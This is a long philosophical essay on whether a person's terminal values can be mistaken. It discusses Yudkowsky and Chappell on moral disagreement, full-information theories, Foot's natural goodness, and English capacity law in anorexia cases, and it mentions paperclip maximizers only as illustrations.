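Yudkowsky explained what people mean by "wrong" in terms of their own moralities. Chappell objected with an example in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. On Yudkowsky's account, Bob's statement is true if his morality prohibits abortion, and Sally's is true if hers allows it. Both could be right, and they would then disagree no more than a man who says "I am hungry" and a woman who says "I'm not". But Bob and Sally plainly disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky had not explained morality.

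Yudkowsky replied that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same subject and one of them could be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had ruled out error by supposing that nobody could dispute what Bob's morality says. Yudkowsky uses "Bob's morality" to mean the process that would produce Bob's verdicts if it ran to the end without mistakes, not the list of opinions Bob would give if asked, so Bob himself may not know what it says. Even a process with a short description can have results that nobody can see from the description. Yudkowsky mentions a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, with only six states and two symbols that writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops.

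*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes imaginary birds who care, for its own sake, about having a prime number of stones in the nest. Suppose one of these birds is proud of her nest of 91 stones. The number looks prime, but another bird can show that it isn't by laying the stones out in seven rows of 13. The first bird was wrong about whether her nest met a standard she cares about. A visitor who doesn't care how many stones are in a nest could learn to pick out the prime ones, but he would have no quarrel with either bird.

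Bob might believe that a fetus is aware of the outside world, and change his mind about abortion when he learns that it isn't. That mistake affects only what he wants as a means. He might also have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. Clearing up that confusion would change his account of his own terminal values, because he would state different general rules about which beings matter for their own sake.

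Some errors are harder to notice. Perhaps Bob grew up Christian and now rejects that influence, but it still sways his judgment of abortion. He thinks his present values condemn abortion, but the verdict is left over from his childhood. Yudkowsky says he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to take Bob's word in a case like this. Or Bob might believe that the word of God determines what is right and that the Bible forbids abortion. Yudkowsky treats this as a mistake about what morality is, which could add false rules throughout Bob's thinking. A believer would say Yudkowsky is the one who is mistaken, but the two would at least be disagreeing about a matter of fact.

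A defender of Robert Miles can treat Bob's errors as false beliefs, like the gun-control campaigner's mistake about why she cared about crime. Still, the examples make it less useful in practice to say that there is nothing to judge a terminal goal against, because someone who tells you what he wants for its own sake may be wrong about it, and you may be able to show him that.

Yudkowsky also imagines how Bob and Sally would describe their argument if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Sally says that most humans would agree with her if they knew the facts and had heard the arguments that she has. Bob believes the same about his own view. They conclude that they are trying to answer the same question and that at least one of them is wrong. This only requires their moralities to be similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. But neither can fully inspect their own values,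 so they might be wrong to think that they disagree. They agree to treat the question as shared until somebody proves otherwise.

Yudkowsky contrasts them with two machines, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only pencils. The machines would act differently and might fight over materials, but they could agree about exactly how many paperclips and pencils any plan would produce, leaving nothing for either to be wrong about. Yudkowsky thinks that saying "we have nothing to argue about" of another human is an extreme step, and that people shouldn't take it just because they dislike someone's arguments. The evidence that humans share the same kinds of motive supports him, but the evidence that they weigh those motives alike is much weaker.

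### The pill

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for people with whom we share no basis for moral argument. Yudkowsky imagines a pill that would give a psychopath the concern for others that most people have. A psychopath who would choose to take it if he knew all the facts still shares a moral frame of reference with us. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his own ability to care about others was damaged. He accepts that some psychopaths might refuse it whatever anyone told them.

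One reader objected that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about people. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "damaged", not "missing". He values humanity and would not want to be alone in some empty region of the space of possible minds. This explains why a person with weak concern for others might want more of it, but it gives a person with no concern for others no reason to want any.

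The test can also give the wrong result. A psychopath might take the pill to impress a parole board. He would have a good reason to take it, but the reason would be his freedom, so appealing to it would be instrumental advice. So we need to know why he would take the pill as well as whether he would.

Another reader reversed the example. Suppose you learn that you care about other people more than is normal, and someone offers you a pill to correct that. If you want to stay close to the rest of humanity, you have the same reason to take it as a psychopath with that wish has to take his. You would probably refuse, because by your present standards caring less would be a loss, but a psychopath can refuse his pill by his present standards too. The test can show whether a person has something in him that a critic could appeal to, but not which of two people cares about others to the right degree.

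A third reader asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that the man would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking only about the values people would enforce against others, which include neither his own heterosexuality nor a taste for pepperoni pizza. This restriction stops his account from treating every unusual desire as an error. It also excludes most of the ends that people call stupid, such as stamp collecting, because hardly anyone wants to ban them.

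In the later footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that it can make sense to tell a human "I think you are valuing the wrong things, here." A human has preferences about which preferences to have, and you may share many of them, so some arguments might move him in ways he never expected. He might feel that he had been following a moral standard outside himself all along. They contrast him with a superintelligent machine that wants only tiny cubes. It could predict exactly which jokes you would find funny without being amused, and it would be just as unmoved by your arguments about what it ought to want.

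The footnote seems to describe a kind of criticism that Miles leaves out. A man might enjoy humiliating people, want it for its own sake, know that he does, and hate this about himself. A friend who tells him he shouldn't want it is saying that one of his ends fails a standard he accepts. She isn't correcting a false belief or suggesting a better means to that end. Miles could answer that the man has a second goal, to be a decent person, and that his cruelty gets in the way of it. That is a fair description when he acts on the desire, but it fits less well when he doesn't, because he hates having the desire at all.

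### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have also tried to say when a person's aims are mistaken by a standard that comes from that person. Loeb (1995) called theories that use full information for this purpose "enormously popular". They are attractive because when someone learns more and then wants something different, the new desire often looks like an improvement.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the facts that bear on a desire, without praise, blame or offers of reward from anyone. Brandt called the desire rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would fade. For example, someone who went without money as a child might crave it as an adult far more than its uses could explain. The craving is irrational in Brandt's sense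 if it would fade once he had thought often enough about what money can and can't do for him.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) developed a different version. Railton imagines a second version of an actual person, A. This second version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in choosing means. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because the two may need different things. For instance, A+ doesn't want more knowledge because his is already complete, but he might well want A to seek more.

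Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and longs for a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, though he can't tell. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie dislikes clear liquids and how quickly they would help, and he would want Lonnie to drink them despite the dislike. Railton concludes that clear liquids, not milk, are good for Lonnie, whatever he currently wants.

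Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires a person to know only established facts, whereas Railton requires full information, and that only Railton asks what someone would want himself to want. Brandt then judges whether a desire is rational, while Railton describes what is good for a person. Railton holds that reason does not compel people to adopt a belief or practice independently of the ends they happen to have.

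Lonnie's doctor can see that he needs water without sharing any of his values. On Railton's account, the similarity between people mainly helps critics guess what someone else would want if he knew more, but it isn't what makes their criticism correct.

Railton accepts this view's awkward consequence that a few people might flourish through things the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather call such ends cruel or philistine than claim they could never be good for anyone, a claim he suspects is wishful thinking.

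### Who "we" are

David Lewis (1999) proposed in *Dispositional theories of value* that something is a value if and only if we, as a group, would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing, in his sense, is to want to want it, and the ideal conditions involve imagining it as fully as possible. On this theory, value depends on human psychology, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable because they may never have imagined it properly.

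Lewis saw that he also had to say who "we" are. The answer makes little difference if everybody would value the same things under ideal conditions. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) discusses what happens if they wouldn't, which he calls the problem of nonconvergence.

In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 99 would value friendship after imagining it as fully as possible, and one man would not. Each way of reading "we" then has an uncomfortable result. If "we" means everyone in the village, the one exception is enough to stop friendship from being a value. If "we" means most of the village, the man is wrong to deny that friendship is a value, but he would become right if enough people like him moved in. If each speaker uses "we" for himself and people like him, the man and his neighbour both speak truly when he calls friendship worthless and she calls it precious,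 so they no longer disagree.

Bob and Sally deal with the difficulty by assuming they belong to the same "we" and withdrawing the assumption if it proves false. People do argue this way, and the approach allows Bob and Sally to be wrong about whether they disagree. But it only postpones the question of what to say about the one man in the village.

### The man who counts blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines a rather similar man whose only pleasure is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

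John Rawls believed that people generally enjoy using their abilities and prefer activities that use more of them. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will usually prefer chess. He called this the Aristotelian Principle and thought it helped to explain why people value friendship, meaningful work and knowledge. The grass counter is an exception, since he is capable of difficult mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Rawls used him to show that a person's good depends on which plan of life would be rational for him, even if he is nothing like other people.

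Before accepting the man's hobby as an end, Rawls suggested that the man might be neurotic. Perhaps he came to dislike company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. If so, he has mistaken a means for an end. It may be an effective means, as few people would interrupt him. A friend could then ask why he avoids people. If he thinks they will all humiliate him, his belief is false, and meeting a few kind people might correct it. None of this makes him irrational, but he would be if he ignored good evidence that people were friendly, or if he decided to find some company and then took no steps to do so.

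Maybe the grass-counter doesn't know what else he could enjoy. Suppose that after three months of cello lessons he would want to play for the rest of his life and be grateful to whoever had talked him into it. His better-informed self would presumably want him to take the lessons. On Railton's account, he is wrong about what is good for him, as Lonnie was about the milk. On Brandt's, his desire to count grass is irrational if it would fade once he had vividly imagined the alternatives. But "irrational" seems harsh for someone who has never tried the cello, and "uninformed" describes him better.

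A third possibility is that he knows all this and wishes he could stop. In Lewis's terms, he wants to count grass but doesn't value it, because he doesn't want to want it. Michael Smith argues in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that if you judge an action to be desirable, either you have some motivation to do it or you are irrational. Tiredness, illness and despair can all remove the motivation, but Smith thinks they would never do so in a perfectly rational person. So if the grass counter sincerely judges that it would be good to visit his sister but feels no inclination to go, he is irrational in Smith's sense. If he has some inclination but counts grass even though he thinks the visit would be better, many philosophers would call him weak-willed, which they usually consider another kind of irrationality. In both cases the fault is a conflict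 between his judgement and his motives. Someone who thought counting grass was the best way to spend a Sunday would not have this conflict.

The remaining case is a man who simply has different values. He has tried the cello, knows what friendship is like for other people, and on reflection is glad to count grass. He is neither mistaken nor irrational, and Rawls says that counting is then good for him and that a rational plan for his life will centre on it.

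Rawls also assumes that there is no feasible way to change the man's condition. Yudkowsky's pill would provide one. Suppose it would let the man enjoy friendship and music as much as other people do. If he would take it after learning what both lives were like, a critic could say that he was missing something by his own standards. If he would refuse it, the critic could still find his life sad or narrow, but could not point to a mistake.

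Even Derek Parfit might not call the man irrational, because he gets pleasure from counting, and pleasure is worth having. There is a clear disagreement only if the man gets no pleasure from counting and has no further purpose in doing it, like Quinn's man who turns on radios. Parfit would then say that the man has no reason to count and is irrational to want to. Railton would still ask what the man's better-informed self would want for him.

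### Disagreement that no argument could settle

In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Chappell clarified that his example of Bob and Sally did not assume that people always know what their own morality implies. He was imagining that Bob's morality, when fully worked out, prohibits abortion and Sally's does not. He thinks they would still disagree, even if no argument could move either of them. Yudkowsky's theory implies that they are talking past each other, like the two machines, and Chappell considers this a significant drawback.

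Chappell thinks moral claims are about standards that all fully reasonable agents would share. Actual humans are not fully reasonable. Bob, for example, might insist that abortion is wrong even though this conflicts with other things he says, and perhaps only brain surgery could change his mind. Chappell wants to be able to say that Bob is still mistaken. He doubts that Yudkowsky can say this if Bob's morality is whatever Bob would believe after hearing all the facts and arguments, because Bob's stubbornness would affect what he would then believe.

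Yudkowsky can probably account for stubbornness by requiring that Bob's values develop without bad reasoning, much as Railton requires that A+ make no mistakes in choosing means. He would then agree with Chappell that the stubborn Bob is mistaken. They would still disagree about a Bob who reasons perfectly and whose values still differ from Sally's.

Another reader asked Chappell what he meant by "fully reasonable". A superintelligent pencil maximizer might understand human ethics better than any philosopher. If Chappell calls it unreasonable because it lacks his moral principles, he has only given those principles a new name. Chappell answered that some facts about what is reasonable have no further explanation. He compared the pencil maximizer to a counterinductivist, a mind that expects the future to be unlike the past. It might revise its beliefs correctly by its own standards, but we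 would still call it unreasonable because of its starting assumption. If there are basic facts about what it is reasonable to expect, there might also be some about what it is reasonable to want.

Chappell is right that a mind can be mistaken without anyone being able to convince it. The counterinductivist's predictions will keep failing, but it would take a long run of failures as a sign that success was coming. Still, we know what it is wrong about, because it predicts that the sun won't rise and the sun rises. Nothing similar happens to someone with strange values. As Yudkowsky has put it elsewhere, reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at a choice of goals. Chappell needs to identify something that the pencil maximizer is wrong about, and the comparison with the counterinductivist doesn't do that.

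### Whether shared values can count against anyone

An early commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* argued that appeals to what all humans share are useless in a moral argument, because the person you are criticising shares it too. Telling someone that their moral view is wrong because it is contrary to human nature is close to a contradiction, because no human could hold such a view.

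The commenter is right about people who call a view unnatural and give no further argument. But the commenter overlooks that two people can start from the same standard and reach different conclusions because one of them has made a mistake. Both birds care about prime numbers, so the discovery that 91 is 7 × 13 gives both a reason to reject the nest of 91 stones. A bird that didn't care about primes would have no such reason.

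The objection is stronger when nobody has made a mistake and two people weigh the same motives differently. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay about teaching human values to AI systems, describes evolved moral intuitions as a partial ordering of outcomes. They rank some outcomes clearly, since almost everyone would say that an AI shouldn't kill all humans, but leave many other pairs unranked. Many complete systems of values fit the clear rankings and differ everywhere else, so two people can disagree about the unranked pairs without either going against the rankings they share.

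Another of Yudkowsky's readers described how values could diverge even between minds of identical design. Suppose two machines are built to make copies of the first object somebody hands them. One gets a paperclip and the other a pencil, so they end up wanting different things. If experience fixes some human terminal values in this way, people with the same mental machinery could end up with ends that no further information would reconcile. Someone else suggested that cultural differences might disappear as people learned about the other cultures they could have grown up in. This could well happen to people who hold their customs only because they have never seen any others, but the paperclip machine could learn everything about pencils without wanting to make one.

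### Whether reflection would bring people together

Joe Carlsmith similarly questions whether human values would reliably converge on reflection. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he calls the idea that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Yudkowsky has argued that the future would be worthless if people lost their capacity for boredom and repeated one perfect experience for ever, or if they spent their lives in machines that gave them experiences without any contact with reality. Carlsmith's first examples are friends of his who would be happy with such a future. If they would still endorse it after reflection, they are no better than paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards.

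Differences like these may not show in everyday life. A classical utilitarian wants as much pleasure as possible after subtracting suffering, whereas a negative utilitarian wants only to minimise suffering. Both would give a painkiller to an injured child. Suppose they now have to choose between a universe containing 1,000 units of pleasure and one unit of suffering, and a universe with nobody in it:

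| | Inhabited universe | Empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | 1,000 − 1 = 999 | 0 |
| Negative utilitarian | −1 | 0 |

The first strongly prefers the inhabited universe and the second prefers the empty one. Carlsmith chose this pair because such people often resemble each other closely, even in how they think and which blogs they read. He also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who suggests that moral systems agree about familiar cases because people designed them to fit those cases, but disagree about extreme ones.

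Selfishness is a more ordinary obstacle. If Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, they have the same kind of desire but want different outcomes. More information might change what each of them asks for, but it wouldn't necessarily make either of them care about the other.

Railton gives some reason to expect convergence. He observes that people who want markedly different things, such as different careers or styles of life, usually have different beliefs too, and that their desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. If the beliefs cause the desires, full information should make people's desires more alike. But desires might instead shape beliefs, because people look for information about things they already want, and a shared upbringing could explain why people have similar beliefs and desires.

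Carlsmith mainly worries about an agent that turns its values into one consistent goal and then reshapes the universe to fit. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximizer, and he advises against dwelling on the question even for AI systems. A critic who tells a friend that he is wasting his life needs only enough common ground for this one choice, not agreement about the whole universe, and she can find out whether they have it by talking to him. Sally makes a larger claim when she says that most humans would come to agree with her about abortion, and although she may be right, nobody has shown it.

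### Values that evolution produced

If humans share values because they evolved, sharing them may not prove anything. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this worry with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have had the same effect whether or not the belief was true.

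In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like a pill of this kind, because it favoured attitudes that helped people to reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not a concern for everyone's welfare. Other philosophers have used such arguments against people's belief in retribution or their preference for their own species. Joyce and Street have used them against moral values in general.

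Dale and Saad stress that all these arguments are extremely controversial, and they consider the sweeping ones the least plausible. When an argument threatens a large share of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs. If an argument did discredit every value, nobody could correct their values either, because their judgements about how to do so would have the same origin.

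The threat is greatest for someone like Chappell, who thinks that moral standards are independent of what any particular person wants. He has to explain how natural selection could have led people towards those standards. Street holds instead that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so if evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. The rules of politeness could easily have been different, but we don't conclude that our beliefs about them are unjustified, because our attitudes settle the rules.

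Even on a view like Street's, people may change their values when they learn where those values came from. Bob would give up his view on abortion if he discovered that it came from a religious upbringing he now rejects. He might also give up his distrust of foreigners if he learned that distrust once helped his ancestors to survive. Yet if he learns that he loves his children because such love helped his ancestors' genes to spread, he will almost certainly go on loving them and see no reason to stop. Natural selection produced both the distrust and the love, so their origin can't explain why he would give up one and keep the other. He decides by consulting the rest of what he cares about, much of which also evolved.

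## Judging a value as a defect in a member of the species

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot proposed a standard for criticising a person's ends that does not depend on what that person cares about. She argued that we judge a human will as we judge an owl's eyesight or an oak's roots, by whether it does what a member of that species needs it to do. Michael Thompson worked out much of the logic of these judgements, and Rosalind Hursthouse used them to explain which character traits are virtues. If they are right, a person's ends may be defective even if that person would still endorse them after learning all the facts.

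### The wolf that does not hunt

Foot's example is a wolf that eats what the pack kills but takes no part in the hunt. The judgement about it has this form:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf eats with the pack but does not hunt with it.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

The opening premise describes how members of a species live when nothing goes wrong, even if most of them don't live that way. Thompson points out that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they can breed. Not every truth of this kind sets a standard for judging individuals. Foot mentions the blue patch on a blue tit's head, which may play no part in the bird's life. If so, a tit without the patch has nothing wrong with it, whereas a peacock with a poor tail does, because he needs the tail to attract a mate.

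Levy (2009) notes that these judgements do not vary from case to case. A slow deer is still defective on a day when a fast one runs into a trap. The defect also need not harm the animal that has it. An idle wolf, for example, may be the best fed in its pack.

Foot applied the same form to people:

1. Human beings get what they need partly by relying on one another's promises.
2. This man breaks his promises whenever it suits him.
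3. So his will is defective in that respect.

She did not think a good human life consists only of surviving and having children, as a wolf's might. Hursthouse says the traits of a good social animal serve four ends: its own survival, the continuance of its species, its enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. She adds that reason changes how humans pursue all four.

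By this standard, most hobbies are not defects. A man who devotes his life to model railways may still keep his promises, look after his health and be kind to his brother. A psychopath's indifference to other people is a much clearer defect. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, probably has a clear defect too, since human beings have to look after their own futures.

### From a defective will to an irrational one

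A Humean can accept that a psychopath is defective as a human being and still regard him as perfectly rational. Foot once held a similar view. Voorhoeve describes how she first argued that everyone has reason to cultivate courage, temperance and wisdom, because they are useful whatever a person wants, but later came to think that someone could recognise the rules of morality, like those of etiquette, and have no reason to follow them.

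In *Natural Goodness* Foot changed her mind again. *Foot's Natural Goodness and the Good of Nature* quotes her proposal that we see "goodness as setting a necessary condition of practical rationality". Philosophers usually decide what rationality is and then ask whether it is rational to be good. Foot thought that nobody could say what rationality is without saying what a good human will is like. Warren Quinn had influenced her by asking why practical rationality would matter so much if it served shameful ends as well as any others.

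Her argument starts from prudence. Like Parfit, she thought it foolish to ruin your future for a trivial pleasure, even if you don't care about that future now. She argued that if your own future gives you a reason to act whether or not you care about it, other people's needs do too, because humans depend on both kinds of concern. A strict Humean will reject the claim about prudence, as Street does in the case of the reckless mountaineer.

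Foot's last article, *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), tests the idea on a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose to be hanged rather than join the SS, though joining would have brought him rewards. A theory that equates rationality with self-interest has trouble explaining how his choice could be rational. On a desire-based theory, his choice was rational only because he cared more about staying out of the SS than about living, and a boy who cared less would have been just as rational to join. On Foot's view, what the SS did gave both boys a reason to refuse, and a boy who could not see that reason would have been reasoning badly.

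### McDowell's wolf

John McDowell's *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), which appeared before Foot's book, imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It has always hunted with the pack, but it can now consider alternatives, and it asks why it should go on hunting. The other wolves might reply that wolves need to hunt together to eat. The wolf can agree and still notice that it would eat just as well if it stayed behind while they hunted. It can't work out what to do from a truth about wolves in general, just as you can't work out how many teeth you have from the fact that human beings have 32.

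McDowell thought that people with a good upbringing learn to see, for example, that a friend's trouble is a reason to help. In his view, this reason needs no support from facts about the species.

Foot can reply that the wolf must use some standard when it asks for a reason. It seems to assume that only its own meals count, and that assumption needs defending as much as any other. If reasoning well includes giving weight to what others need, the wolf has already been given a reason and failed to recognise it. Foot also considered someone who asks why his species should matter to him. She thought that a person who wants a reason for doing what reason requires is asking for one where no further reason can be given.

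This reply shows that an egoist has no neutral argument for counting only his own interests, but it does not give Foot a neutral argument against him. The would-be swimmer who never gets into the pool at least fails by the standard of his own decision, whereas the idle wolf may never have made a decision that it failed to carry out.

### How a species lives and what selection favoured

Foot judges a trait by the part it plays in a creature's life, whatever its evolutionary history. Biologists, by contrast, often mean by a trait's function the effect that made natural selection favour it. Suppose idle wolves get hurt less often than hunters and so leave more pups. Selection then favours idleness, at least while idle wolves are rare, and by the biologist's standard an idle wolf may be working exactly as it should. Linda Mealey's theory of psychopathy has the same implication for ruthless people,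 but Foot could still call both the wolves and the people defective.

But if selection does not determine how human beings live, someone has to decide that keeping promises belongs to the human way of life and that cheating departs from it. An observer would find people in every society who keep promises and people who cheat when nobody is looking. Hursthouse accepts that nobody can make this decision from outside ethics. She thinks the characteristic human way of living is one that we can see we have reason to follow, so we have to examine our ethical beliefs a few at a time in the light of the rest. This seems sensible, but it makes the standard less useful against an opponent. A man who thinks that contempt for outsiders is part of a healthy human life will dispute his critic's description of that life, and the critic will again have to argue about what is worth caring about.

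The standard might also condemn people who do no harm. If a wolf that does not hunt is defective, then nuns and gay men without children may seem defective for not helping the species to continue. Foot answered that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be, because human good differs from the good of an animal or a plant. Someone's work might give her a good reason to live without a family. Hursthouse answers that she is assessing character traits, such as honesty and temperance, and that sexual orientation isn't one.

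These answers are surely right about gay and childless people, but they are persuasive partly because most of their readers already see nothing wrong with being either. In 1950, a critic could have used the same form of argument, with a different description of human life, to reach the opposite conclusion.

### Anorexia and the wish to be thin

People with anorexia nervosa severely restrict what they eat, intensely fear gaining weight, and may die of starvation. Some patients seem to have an end that looks irrational in itself and that they keep even when they clearly understand the facts. Philosophers usually have to invent examples of such ends.

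In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that tests whether a patient understands her condition and treatment, sees that the information applies to her, and can reason about it. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, the researchers suspected from their clinical work that this test might not suit people with anorexia, so they added open interviews about how the patients thought.

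The interviews showed that patients could understand the risks and reason well about them, yet care more about being thin than about staying alive, which the test had missed. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which summarises this line of research, adds that some people feel the disorder is part of their identity, while others want to recover but are unable to choose it or to act on the choice. Ten patients are too few to show how common any of this is.

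Jacinta Tan and her colleagues called values that arise from anorexia nervosa "pathological values" and asked whether they should carry the same weight as other values. One reason to think they shouldn't is that severely ill patients' values about life and death can change after recovery. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had the illness or had recently had it. The women generally thought compulsory treatment was right when a patient's life was in danger. Their relationships with parents and staff mattered more to them than whether anyone had restricted their choices.

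Critics object to doctors discounting pathological values. *The ability to value* argues that judging a patient incapable because of what she values violates value neutrality, the principle that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. Doctors respect a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, although he too puts something above his own survival, as did the farm boy whom Foot admired for doing so.

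A defender of Tan can answer that the value's origin matters, not its content. A doctor can discount a wish because an illness produced it, without having any opinion about thinness. But doctors diagnose the illness partly by an intense fear of gaining weight. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the complaint that some assessments of capacity are circular, because they presume incapacity from the diagnosis. Recovery does not settle the matter either, since people's deepest concerns may also change when they fall in love or lose their faith. We need some account of what makes a change in values a malfunction.

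### A legal test that permits unwise choices

The law in England and Wales tries to avoid judging values. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone has the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to establish it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". A person lacks capacity only if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, she cannot do at least one of these things:

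- understand the relevant information;
- retain it;
- use or weigh it in making the decision; or
- communicate the decision.

In anorexia cases the argument is usually about whether the patient can use and weigh the relevant information. 39 Essex Chambers' *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB* (2020) describes a woman of 28 who had been ill since she was 13. She refused tube feeding under restraint, knowing she would probably die. She wrote that the illness was a powerful voice in her but that this decision was her own, made because the treatment was terrible and had almost no chance of working. Her doctors agreed that she should not have it.

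The judge nevertheless found that AB lacked capacity. According to the barristers' summary, her fixed beliefs about food and weight were more than subjective values, and they stopped her from balancing the considerations. The judge thought the clearest sign of this was that AB did not want to die and saw many reasons to go on living.

That inference is stronger for her failure to eat than for her refusal of treatment. Not eating conflicts with wanting to live if you know that you must eat to live, but refusing a painful treatment that you and your doctors expect to fail does not. AB's lawyers objected that the judge's reasoning would mean that nobody with anorexia could ever have capacity to decide about treatment for it. 39 Essex Chambers find it hard to disagree with them when the illness is severe and long-lasting.

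Mrs Justice Arbuthnot (2025), in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*, rejected the general conclusion. She wrote that capacity depends on the person's state of health and on whether the illness makes her unable to decide. Yet by 2025 no published judgment of the Court of Protection, which hears these cases, had found that a patient with anorexia had capacity to refuse nutrition. Arbuthnot found that Patricia, then 25, lacked capacity. Patricia had repeatedly said she wished to live but would not take the food she needed.

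Clinicians' judgments are less uniform. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 adult women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The difference may be partly because the women in court are among the most gravely ill, and partly because of doctors' attitudes to values. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave a case description to 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan 23 per cent believed that patients with anorexia lack capacity, compared with 32 per cent in the UK and 35 per cent in the US. The physicians who believed this put significantly more emphasis on pathological values than the others did.

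A finding about capacity does not settle what doctors may do. *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)* summarises a 2025 case in which the court agreed that a patient known as FF lacked capacity but found that forced feeding would be futile and highly burdensome, and so not in her best interests. In 2026 hospital staff were feeding Patricia by tube against her wishes under the Mental Health Act 1983, and she asked the Court of Protection to declare that she had capacity and that the feeding was not in her best interests. Mr Justice Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005*, found reason to believe that she lacked capacity, without finally deciding the point, and held that the court had no power to make the orders she wanted. Under the 1983 Act, the clinician in charge can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent even if she has capacity, although the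 patient can still challenge the treatment by judicial review or under the Human Rights Act.

### Wakefield's definition of disorder

The 1983 Act allows doctors to override a refusal because the patient has a mental disorder, so a great deal depends on what a disorder is. Jerome Wakefield's *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992) gives a definition that would distinguish a malfunction from a mere change. A condition is a disorder if and only if:

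- it harms the person, by the standards of her culture; and
- it results from the failure of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function, meaning an effect that helps to explain why the mechanism evolved.

A widow's grief can be as painful as depression, but it is probably what her capacity for attachment normally produces after a loss, so it is not a disorder. A man who has no taste for sweet things may have a failed mechanism, but he has no disorder if the failure does him no harm. Likewise, even if someone showed that homosexuality resulted from a failed mechanism, which nobody has, it would not be a disorder unless it harmed gay people. People in a prejudiced culture might claim that it did, so Wakefield has to separate the harm a condition does from the harm other people do to those who have it.

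Anorexia seems to satisfy both conditions. It is plainly harmful, and the mechanisms that control appetite presumably evolved to make starving people eat. But in 2003 Shan Guisinger proposed that the ability to ignore hunger and stay active while starving once helped people to leave places where food had run out. If she is right, part of the illness may be a mechanism doing what it evolved to do, but in disastrous circumstances. To satisfy the evolutionary condition, doctors would then have to identify some other failure, perhaps in whatever should switch the response off when there is food. They would keep treating patients while they looked for it, which suggests that their reasons for treating anorexia do not depend on its evolutionary history.

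### Whether a disordered value is irrational

A disease that stops a man's body from making enough testosterone may leave him with no sexual desire. On Wakefield's definition, he has a disorder if this harms him. A mechanism has failed, and he has lost something that most people value for its own sake. But nobody would call him irrational for not wanting sex. Conversely, the man who decides to give up smoking but does nothing about it is irrational and may have no disorder.

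Some patients with anorexia have both problems. A 2023 judgment published by The National Archives records that Patricia told a psychiatrist she knew she wanted to do something but that her eating disorder stopped her. If she intends to live and believes she must eat more to do so, but does not intend to eat more, she is instrumentally incoherent. If she intends to eat more but the illness prevents her, she needs help but has not reasoned badly.

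Suppose another patient has no such conflict. She has thought about death, has no false beliefs about her body or her chances, and consistently prefers being thin to staying alive. Wakefield could call her disordered. Derek Parfit would call her irrational, because being thin is not worth dying for. Foot could say that a human being who values thinness above her life has a defective will. To call the patient irrational, Foot also needs the claim that a good will is part of practical rationality, which McDowell's wolf would question. A Humean who rejects that claim can agree that the patient is gravely ill but deny that she has made a mistake. Her doctors may still be right to feed her if they can save her life and have good reason to expect she will be glad of it later.

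## The orthogonality of intelligence and goals

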